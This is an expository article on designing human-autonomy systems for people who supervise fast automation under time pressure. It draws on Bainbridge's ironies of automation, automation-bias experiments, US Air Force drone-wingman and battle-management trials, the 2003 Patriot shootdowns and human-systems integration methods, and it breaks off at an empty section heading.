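# Human Factors in the Early Design of Human-Autonomy Systems Under Time Pressure

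## People supervising fast autonomous systems

In a human-autonomy system, people share a task with one or more machines that choose and carry out actions without step-by-step instruction. Examples include an airliner on autopilot with its two pilots, a chemical plant whose computers hold temperatures and pressures steady while a crew watches from a control room, and a car that steers itself along a motorway with a driver behind the wheel. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment. Researchers in the field have long been interested in these systems because the people in them have little to do most of the time, but must make a decision within minutes or seconds when something goes wrong.

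These systems usually rely on supervisory control, in which the machine does the continuous work while a person sets its goals, monitors whether it is pursuing them properly, and decides when to overrule it. This lets one person look after far more machinery than they could operate by hand, but it also removes much of the feedback that manual control provides. A driver steering by hand constantly makes small corrections and feels the result of each one, and so learns without trying how the car is behaving on this road in this wind. A driver who only sets the car's speed and lane learns almost none of this.

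### Time required and time available

Time pressure, in a form simple enough to calculate, is the time a task requires divided by the time available for it. Suppose a control-room operator needs 40 seconds to read an alarm, find the faulty valve and close it:

- 40 seconds required ÷ 80 seconds available = 0.5
- 40 seconds required ÷ 32 seconds available = 1.25

At a ratio of 0.5, the operator has time to check the diagnosis before acting. At 1.25, the job takes longer than the time available, so the operator has to skip a step, guess, or finish too late. The pressure is already high as the ratio nears 1, because the time required varies. An operator who was looking at another screen when the alarm sounded may need 60 seconds for the same job.

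A high ratio can arise in two ways. Some processes are fast, with only seconds between the first sign of trouble and the damage. Others are slow but produce a sudden deadline, as when a plant drifts unnoticed for hours and then reaches a limit. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, drew design consequences from the speed of failure. If a failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. If the process can safely wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For failures between these extremes, operators may "buy time" with responses made automatic by frequent practice on a realistic simulator. If the response needs more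 separate actions than a person can make in the time available, the machine must perform some of them.

In a slow process, the automation itself can create a sudden deadline. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the trend is beyond control. The operator then receives, all at once, a problem that has been growing for a long time. A designer can give the operator more time by having the automation report how much it is compensating. Such a report would not gain any time in a failure that lasts three seconds from start to finish.

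### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate partly because they regard human operators as unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about how to support. Automation takes away the easy parts of the job and leaves the rare, hard interventions, which the operator now has less practice for.

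Bainbridge described how two kinds of skill decline without practice, the first of which is manual. An experienced process operator can bring the output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may now control the process like a novice. On taking over, they may set the process swinging, and then cannot easily tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Something is also already wrong when they take over, and the task requires more skill than average.

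The other kind is cognitive, and has long-term and short-term sides. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they develop this sort of knowledge only by applying it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The short-term side is the operator's current picture of the process: what state it is in, what it will probably do next, and what the operator plans to do about it. Much of this is now called situation awareness. The picture takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the plant. Somebody who must take over from an automatic system in a hurry lacks that time and acts on minimal information.

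Bainbridge argued that people cannot simply watch an automated system more carefully. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, she wrote that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If designers installed a computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

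As one remedy, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, whose findings were mixed. In one, by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young, people did better with manual control when they had a single control loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. So the ironies are not a case for doing everything by hand, since a busy pilot may well be safer with the automation.

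The condition Bainbridge described is called being "out of the loop", which means no longer following the task closely enough to intervene well. The loop is the cycle of observing, deciding, acting and observing the result. A person can be out of the loop while awake, in the right seat and looking at the right display. This increases the time required in the time-pressure ratio, because the person must first find out what is going on. How much a higher degree of automation weakens intervention is an empirical question.

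### One pilot, several aircraft

These difficulties come together in the US Air Force's programme to buy uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026), a set of Air Force briefing slides, contrasts the direct control of older remotely piloted aircraft with "intent-based commands and monitoring". People are to "battle manage" the new aircraft in teams rather than fly them. This closely matches the definition of supervisory control, but the task is complicated by the supervisor also being in a fighter during combat.

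Two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, are in production as of December 2026. Their prototypes first flew in August and October 2025, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, and the Air Force ordered both types in June 2026, after a crash interrupted testing of the General Atomics aircraft. The Air Force's announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, gives a target of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The Air Force buys the software that flies the missions separately from the airframes. Six companies may compete to supply it, and the Air Force is due to choose a main provider for the first batch by summer 2027, a year after ordering the aircraft.

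The number of drones one pilot will direct is unsettled, at least publicly. In March 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, calculated a figure of 1,000 drones by assigning two to each of 300 F-35s and 200 planned new fighters. By September 2024, as Janes reported, he was describing three to five per fighter as a starting point and discussing larger numbers. The highest figure in circulation, eight, comes from Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, who said in January 2025 that an F-35 could already control that many. This is a manufacturer's statement about the aircraft's capability and doesn't address how well the pilot would perform. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that past proposals ranged from 3 to 8 per crewed fighter and calls the current expectation unclear.

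A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the number of aircraft matters. Suppose each uncrewed aircraft needs one decision from the pilot during a 30-second stretch of an engagement, and each decision takes 6 seconds. Three aircraft then require 18 seconds, a ratio of time required to time available of 0.6. Eight require 48 seconds, a ratio of 1.6, before the pilot has spent any time flying the fighter. Real requests would arrive less evenly. Software that made half of the decisions itself would halve the time required, but the pilot would then know less about those decisions.

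Air Force officials seem to disagree about how serious the problem is. In January 2025 Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the service's director of force design, was encouraged by tests and simulations in which fairly simple autonomy had cut pilots' workload enough for them to use more drones than planners had expected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. On 1 December 2026 Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the service's acquisition office, sounded much less comfortable. He said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general, and warned of "drowning people in the data" once the Air Force connects everything. The two accounts are compatible if Kunkel was thinking mainly of the effort of giving orders and Cropsey of the information that comes back. Both are officials' judgements rather than measurements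 of pilots at work.

The flight tests so far give little basis for choosing between them. In October 2026 a single F-22 pilot gave high-level directives in flight to a single FQ-44 prototype (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). A test reported in November involved several aircraft in formation, but autonomy software flew them and carried out long-range combat tactics, so the test is evidence about the software (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Navy F-35 pilots have directed several drones at once from touchscreen tablets, but in a simulator (Fletcher, 2026, *Navy F35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*). The first large exercise to combine the Air Force's new drones with crewed fighters was only beginning in early December 2026. Four drones, two of each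 design, flew to Florida for it. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes an officer of the unit preparing them for service, who hoped that such small steps would build pilots' trust.

### The case for speed

The people who want these aircraft have serious reasons for putting a pilot in this position. One is that the Air Force's combat fleet has shrunk while China's has grown, and uncrewed aircraft are a cheaper way to add what officers call mass, meaning more aircraft and so more targets for an opponent to worry about. Another is the pilots' survival. Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, recalled asking a crew who were developing tactics for the drones why there was so little resistance to them. A young fighter pilot replied that "these things are going to save our lives". Kendall added that in simulations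 the side with the drones was beating the side without them and losing no crewed fighters, as Defense News (2026) reported. These wins were only simulated, but they explain the enthusiasm.

In the same talk as the warning about data, Cropsey described the aim as faster and better decisions. Military officers call the sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting the OODA loop, and hold that the side which completes it sooner forces the other to react to a situation that has already changed. For Cropsey, winning means going through that loop "at light speed" compared with everything around it. The general's advice to the acquisition team was "speed kills, wear a seatbelt", meaning that they should go faster toward a definite outcome without being reckless. On this view, slow decisions endanger the pilot, and a design meant to protect people by giving them longer to think may get them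 killed.

The Air Force has so far declined to remove the person from drone operations, although doing so would be the simplest way to gain speed. Kunkel said that fully autonomous drones would not comply with "the American way of war". He also gave a practical reason, that an opponent is less likely to cut the link to a drone when the person directing it is in an aircraft close by. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, on a July 2026 test in which an FQ-44 prototype fired a missile at a digital target, stressed human oversight of weapon release. The pilot's job is difficult because the service wants decisions made at a machine's pace and also wants a person to answer for the most serious of them.

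### What the concept has to settle

Cropsey proposes making the pilot's decisions feel as intuitive as using a phone, which is enormously complex inside but easy to use. This is surely part of the solution, but somebody must decide in advance what the pilot will not see, and Bainbridge had noted four decades earlier that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide the beginnings of abnormal ones. And if the plan gives one person eight aircraft and the decisions reserved for that person take longer than the fight allows, a better display may shorten each decision a little but still not leave enough time for them all.

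Designers of human-autonomy systems that work under time pressure must decide which human limits to settle in the concept, when they choose what the machine is for and what it leaves to people, and which they can handle later through displays, training and procedures. In the wingman programme, some choices look easy to revise. The software is separate from the airframe so that the Air Force can update it quickly, and in July 2026 BAE Systems was still showing a prototype helmet display for pilots who direct drones (Sampson, 2026, *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*). The Air Force has also moved experiments with operators earlier to shape tactics before the aircraft enter service. Other choices become difficult to change earlier in the programme. Kendall's ratio of two drones per fighter, an assumption about how the force would fight, became the basis for a planned fleet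 of 1,000 aircraft before any pilot had directed one of the new designs in flight.

Designers should not simply do everything early. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to human factors engineering itself. The discipline relies mainly on training, procedures, design and automation, and they argue that these remedies, design included, can increase the problem they are supposed to reduce. An early decision about people can be wrong, and it is then harder to undo than a bad procedure, so the case for settling a particular limit at the concept stage has to rest on evidence about that limit.

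## How time pressure changes decisions made with an automated aid

### What people do when time runs short

A person who is short of time can work faster, look at less information, or switch to a simpler way of deciding. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson observed all three in a 1988 study of choices between gambles, in which participants had to uncover each piece of information on a screen before using it. Under moderate pressure, people mostly sped up and became a little more selective. Under severe pressure, they also tended to switch from evaluating one gamble after another to comparing the gambles on the few attributes that mattered most. This can be sensible, because someone who runs out of time partway through a thorough comparison may have no answer.

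In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders and found that they made about four out of five of the decisions examined without comparing options. The commander recognised the fire as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually works, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if he foresaw no problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The interviews relied on memory, and nobody scored the decisions against the alternatives, so they are better evidence of how commanders decide than of how good their decisions are. Klein's group found firmer evidence of decision quality in chess. When they compared tournament games with fast games played at a few seconds a move, the strongest players' moves lost little quality, while weaker players' moves got clearly worse.

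Researchers have found that time pressure worsens people's judgement. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which it narrowed attention, reduced working memory and strengthened existing biases. One of these biases is anchoring, in which people start from the first figure or suggestion they see, which can be a machine's recommendation, and adjust away from it. When time is short, they stop adjusting too soon. The evidence is more mixed on whether time pressure makes people cling to their own first beliefs. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs, and another in which software testers did not.

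In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying biases, agreed that people can trust intuition if the environment contains regular cues and they have had long practice with good feedback. A fire commander often meets both conditions. Someone supervising reliable automation may not, because they rarely see a real failure and so have little chance to learn what one looks like.

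### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the machine's advice. Where the decision is a number, researchers can measure it by how far the person moves. If a doctor first estimates 20%, the machine recommends 40% and the doctor settles on 30%, then the doctor has moved 10 points and remains 10 points from the advice:

- reliance = 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5

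A value of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. It can cause omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, or commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation.

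Schoeffer, Jakubik and Vössing (2024) stress that reliance is different from decision quality. Relying more on an aid helps people when the aid is better at the task than they are. A person who agrees with wrong advice might also have made the same mistake alone, so a stricter test of automation bias counts only cases in which someone gave up a correct answer after receiving wrong advice.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

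*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) applied this stricter test to 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with advice from a real image-recognition model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on some of the others. In each session, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. When it expired, the software blurred the image, but participants could still answer.

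Reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it (p = 0.005). The test was one-tailed, but the result is also significant in a two-tailed test. Advice also reduced people's average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Time pressure had no significant main effect on accuracy, averaged over the aided and unaided estimates (p = 0.19). This is weak evidence that the countdown was harmless, because a small effect is easy to miss with 28 participants, and accuracy on the unaided estimates alone did decline significantly in a one-tailed test (p = 0.045).

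The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true percentage of tumour cells. They chose 25% because a common form of DNA sequencing requires it. Out of 560 aided estimates, wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgements and right advice corrected 29 errors. Advice could do net harm by this measure while reducing the average error, because an estimate can move much closer to the truth without crossing the threshold, or cross it by moving only a percentage point or two.

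Of the 38 overturned cases, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more common. It may have led to larger errors in these cases, which averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But the errors varied so widely that chance could easily produce a difference of this size between two groups of 19, and the researchers reported it only as a description.

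Another difficulty with the 38 is that pathologists often disagree with each other about tumour percentages, and may well disagree with their own estimates from two weeks before. Nobody in the experiment judged the images a second time without advice, so some of the apparent conversions, in both directions, may be ordinary changes of mind that happened to match the machine's advice.

In their other paper on the same participants, Rosbach and colleagues studied cases where the person's estimate and the machine's advice were wrong in the same direction. When the advice was close to the person's estimate, it influenced the final answer more than that estimate did, and people felt more confident. When it was further away, the two had roughly equal influence. Time pressure seemed to weaken this preference for advice close to one's own estimate, even though it increased reliance overall. Pathologists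 with time to think may therefore be too ready to dismiss advice that differs from their own judgment, while those in a hurry may be less selective about which advice they accept.

### Advice before or after a person's own answer

If early advice acts as an anchor, one remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Swaroop and colleagues tested how much time this takes. Participants recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The machine recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its accuracy was 0.70, with second-best answers counted as half correct. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a clock showing a recommended 60 seconds per alien.

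| When advice appeared | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| With the question | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| After a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Without a timer, it made little difference whether people saw the machine's advice at once or only after giving their own answer. With a timer, those who saw it at once answered 14 seconds faster and adopted more of the machine's bad recommendations, but their accuracy was about the same. Following the machine did little harm here because it was considerably more accurate than a hurried person working alone. The same behaviour could have done much more harm with a worse machine, or if a few errors had mattered far more than the rest.

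The averages also hide individual differences. People who over-relied on the aid in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the second ten. In an exploratory analysis, showing the advice after a first answer instead of before it raised this group's accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The others did about as well either way and were faster when the advice came first.

The smaller experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, found no significant rise in over-reliance when the timer was on. Participants seemed to keep their hurried habits in the untimed blocks that followed timed ones. If that happens outside the laboratory, crews may keep working hurriedly after a busy period ends.

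Time pressure can still harm decisions when people give their own answer before seeing the aid's advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw advice that was wrong half of the time. In one condition, they had to be right within 30 seconds to earn a bonus. The limit tended to make them worse at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The drop was clearest among those who also saw a written explanation generated by a chatbot, although the explanations had helped when there was no time limit. The workers seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than more reliant on the machine, since greater reliance would have led them to accept more of its good advice too. They took about 20 seconds on average, so they rushed more than the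 limit required.

All of these tasks were artificial. The alien puzzles showed everything a person needed on the screen, people can barely beat chance at spotting fake reviews, and real pathologists feel more pressure from a backlog of samples than from a countdown on each one. The experiments are better evidence of how advice and time pressure interact than of how often a trained crew would make mistakes.

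### Machine-generated plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been running experiments closer to real work, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these two-week events, software teams work with battle managers, the officers who assign aircraft and weapons to tasks, to build tools and then try them in simulated combat.

At the first DASH sprint, in April 2025, crews worked through a scenario without machine help and then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold with the tools and that errors were about as common as those people made unaided. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the crews had already worked through one scenario before they got the tools.

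The second sprint, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But he also said not all of the software's options were viable, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software could, for example, pick an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover.

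The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* adds that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent only five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to check the options for one problem, longer than the crews needed to write their own. In practice the software would have to show a short list, and the ranking used to produce it would determine much of the decision.

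By the third sprint, in September 2025, the tools were planning whole sequences of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that they took under a minute and that 97% of the plans from the best tools were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. The gap is very large, though it compares the best tools with typical people, and staff added weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. People who produce so many unworkable plans may not reliably catch a machine's unworkable plans when they check them. Judging a plan may well be easier than writing one, but that needs to be measured separately.

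The 2026 events have mainly extended the approach. In May the Air Force combined tools from the first three sprints, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the effort, said that early trends again showed much faster decisions, though analysis was continuing (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). Researchers collected workload data at a later sprint, in which a member of the Space Force led the operational crew. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the Air Force Research Laboratory's part in DASH, said that a well-designed team can free an operator's mental resources (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). The Air Force's accounts of the 2025 sprints give no figure for how often a crew under pressure accepted an unworkable plan, which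 is what a designer would most want to know. The Air Force could measure this by planting bad plans among the good ones.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system, had to make this kind of judgement in combat. The Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar detects, largely by how they move, and shows them to the crew as symbols on a screen. In eleven days, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

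On 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot air defence system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying towards the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had failed. They could not use a second, unencrypted form of the query because the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

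The board found causes that dated from long before that minute. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although a narrower set would have suited the threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The board also concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was the best check the crew had, but it might have killed them if the missile had been real.

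On 2 April another battery reported a ballistic missile where there was none. Such a missile can descend at more than a kilometre a second, so a crew that first sees one 60 kilometres away has less than a minute. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the false track probably came from interference between radars. A commander ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the system was in its automatic firing mode and launched two missiles. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. The people involved do not seem to have decided to fire. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery targeted a US F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery's radar with a missile, without hurting anyone.

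In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war and judged that its largely automatic operation was a poor match for that war. Engineers had designed it for heavy missile attacks, but the war involved nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition flights. If the computer mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Even a very accurate classifier could therefore be wrong in almost a third of its alarms.

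The Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado fits the definition of a commission error. Calling it automation bias is less helpful, because the term suggests that they neglected available information. A pathologist who doubts the machine can look at the tissue again, but the Patriot crew had a label, an unanswered query and a minute to decide. Urging them to be more vigilant would not have given them much else to check.

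### When to show advice, and in what form

A designer can begin with the ratio of time required to time available. Suppose a decision arrives every 50 seconds and people take as long as they did in the alien experiment. If the advice appears at once, each decision takes 41 seconds and the ratio is 0.82. If it appears only after the person gives a first answer, each decision takes 55 seconds, the ratio is 1.1, and the person falls steadily behind. So the number of decisions given to each person, which the concept largely fixes, also determines whether they have time to form their own answer before seeing the machine's.

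Showing advice immediately is reasonable when the machine is clearly more accurate than a hurried person and a mistake can be undone. If a mistake can't be undone and there are seconds to spare, asking for the person's own judgement before showing the advice seems worth the delay, at least on hard cases. The evidence for this comes mainly from online volunteers solving puzzles, so a designer should test the chosen approach with the real crew, at the real pace, and with some deliberately wrong advice.

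It is harder to decide whether to show a recommendation or only the evidence, because none of these experiments compared the two directly. They do suggest that, to be useful, evidence must be quicker to check than the original question is to answer, and must look different when the recommendation is wrong. In the alien puzzles, the explanation named a symptom that people could verify on the screen. The chatbot's explanations of hotel reviews did not meet these requirements, because it could write an equally fluent case for either answer.

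For a weapon-matching tool, useful evidence might be a note that the plan assumes clear skies. For the Patriot, it might have been the track's speed and angle of descent next to the limits for the missiles Iraq was thought to have, with a warning that the battery could not send the second identification query. A person who must decide within a minute may have time to check only one or two such facts, so designers have to choose them beforehand. If they find no fact a person could check in time, an "accept" button adds very little protection, and they should make the function automatic, with strict limits on where and when it may act.

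## What it means to design for people from the start

Choices that engineers make before there is a cockpit to try out largely determine how many decisions reach a pilot and what the pilot can check before making each one. Human-systems integration (HSI) is the engineering practice of treating human needs and limits as system requirements throughout a system's life. According to Schwartz, Handley and colleagues in *Human Systems Integration*, the US Department of Defense started the practice, and industries around the world now use it. It covers much more than controls and displays. The US Air Force's *HSI Requirements Guide* divides it into nine areas, including the number of people a system needs, their abilities and training, their safety and their living conditions.

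Usability testing of a finished product is much narrower than human-systems integration. Observers watch people who resemble the eventual users carry out tasks with the product, and note where they hesitate or go wrong. Such a test may show that pilots overlook a warning, which is easy to fix. It may also show that a pilot cannot direct eight aircraft at once, but by then the service has bought the aircraft and planned its squadrons around that number. Human-systems integration includes usability tests, but starts them on sketches and mock-ups, while the number of aircraft per pilot can still be changed.

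### Working out what the pilot will have to do

Suppose an air force plans for one fighter pilot to direct four uncrewed aircraft and approve each shot they take. Its engineers would begin with the context of use. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee report written largely for the US Air Force, that context includes the users, their activities, the division of work between people and machines, the situations that can arise and the surrounding organisation. The engineers would watch pilots on training missions and note how long they look at each display, when they are busy on the radio and when a hard turn makes it difficult to lift a hand to a screen.

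They would also interview pilots. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, suggest interviewing three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each, as a bare minimum. The interviewer describes the planned automation and asks about the person's experience with existing systems, including unusual events. Analysts then sort the answers by theme and turn them into requirements. Two of the themes are whether people can see what the machine will do next and whether they can stop or redirect it.

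The next step is goal-directed task analysis, a method that the engineer Mica Endsley developed to find out what information people need. Analysts write down a person's goals, the decisions that each goal requires, and the information that each decision requires. They ignore the existing displays at this stage, because those show only what earlier designers thought useful. Part of the result for the pilot might be:

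- **Goal:** destroy hostile aircraft without hitting friendly ones.
- **Decision:** should this uncrewed aircraft fire at this target?
- **To perceive:** where the target is, what identified it as hostile, and how old that identification is.
- **To understand:** whether the rules allow a shot, and whether any friendly aircraft are close to the target.
- **To project:** where they will all be when the missile arrives.

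The last three items correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. An analysis like this can show that some information is missing from the system. For example, if the uncrewed aircraft does not transmit the age of an identification, no display in the fighter can show it, so designers have to add it to the radio link.

The engineers can then put the decision on a timeline. In this invented example, the target stays within range for 20 seconds after the request:

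| Seconds after request | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The uncrewed aircraft asks for permission to fire |
| 3 | The pilot notices the request |
| 7 | The pilot finds the target on the display |
| 13 | The pilot finishes checking its identification |
| 16 | The pilot finishes checking for friendly aircraft nearby |
| 18 | The pilot answers |
| 20 | The target leaves range |

The ratio of time required to time available is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9, so the pilot has just enough time. If two aircraft request approval at once, the pilot needs 36 seconds and the ratio is 1.8. It is also 1.8 if the pilot spends the first ten seconds evading a missile. A better display is unlikely to halve the time required, so the engineers would probably have to change the concept, for instance by having the aircraft request approval earlier or by giving some approvals to another person. They also need to measure these times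 with real pilots, because untested assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Looking for hazards before the software exists

A timeline covers only the events that somebody thought of. Engineers can search more systematically with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analysis includes people as controllers, who act on their own understanding of the situation, which may be wrong.

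Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as the destruction of a friendly aircraft, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Then they take each command in turn and work out when it would be dangerous. The pilot's approval to fire could be dangerous in four ways:

- The pilot does not give it, and a hostile aircraft survives to shoot.
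- The pilot gives it for a shot at a friendly aircraft.
- The pilot gives it too late, when a friendly aircraft has moved close to the target.
- It stays valid for too long, and the uncrewed aircraft acts on it after the situation has changed.

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. A pilot might approve the wrong shot because the list of requests rearranged itself just as the pilot touched the screen. This suggests a requirement that the list not move while a request is open. STPA does not produce probabilities, so the engineers still must judge which of the many scenarios deserve the most attention.

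In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the machine before anybody writes the software. In an early example from 1983, John Gould and colleagues at IBM had people dictate letters to what seemed to be a typewriter that understood speech, while a typist in another room did the typing. For the wingman concept, somebody in the next room could play the four aircraft, sending requests and responding to the pilot's orders. The team might learn within a day that pilots want to ask a question the planned software could not answer. The main risk is that the hidden person behaves more sensibly than the real software would, so the team should write a script with realistic delays and mistakes.

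Once there is a working prototype, pilots can fly simulated missions with it while the test team introduces failures without warning. An uncrewed aircraft might stop following its orders without reporting a fault, or an identification might arrive 15 seconds late. Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, advised the US Army on tests for future helicopter pilots, who will also direct small uncrewed aircraft. They recommend using a range of realistic scenarios, including difficult and unusual ones, and several complementary measures. Several measures are useful because a pilot may perform well in a test while having no capacity left for anything else.

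*The machine as a partner* describes a similar process for fighter pilots who work with virtual assistants. Simulations helped the team redesign the assistant and adjust the pilots' training. The paper is mainly an account of a method, so it can't show that this method produced a better result than another would have.

### A requirement that a test can fail

This work is useful only if it affects what the contractor has to deliver. "The interface shall be intuitive and keep workload manageable" could not fail a test, because it specifies no task, conditions or threshold. A requirement that could fail might read:

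> While directing four uncrewed aircraft in a simulated engagement, with two requests to fire arriving within 20 seconds, squadron pilots shall approve no more than 5% of requests to fire on friendly aircraft, and shall approve at least 80% of valid requests before the target leaves range.

Limits on both friendly aircraft hit and valid targets missed are necessary, because a pilot could meet the first by refusing every request and the second by approving every request.

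The 5% limit also determines how large the test must be. If pilots really did approve 5% of the bad requests, the probability of seeing no mistakes would be:

- in 20 trials, 0.95²⁰ = 0.36
- in 59 trials, 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.05

Twenty flawless trials would be weak evidence that a design meets the 5% limit, since a design that fails exactly 5% of the time would produce them more than a third of the time. It takes 59 flawless trials to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. Giving 20 pilots three bad requests each would provide 60 trials, but one pilot's answers are not independent of each other, and a pilot who has caught one planted mistake will be looking for the next.

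Even a 5% failure rate would be alarming in a war, and establishing an upper limit of 1% would take 299 trials without a failure. This is a good reason to stop most bad requests before they reach the pilot, instead of relying on the pilot to catch them.

### Nine levels of human readiness

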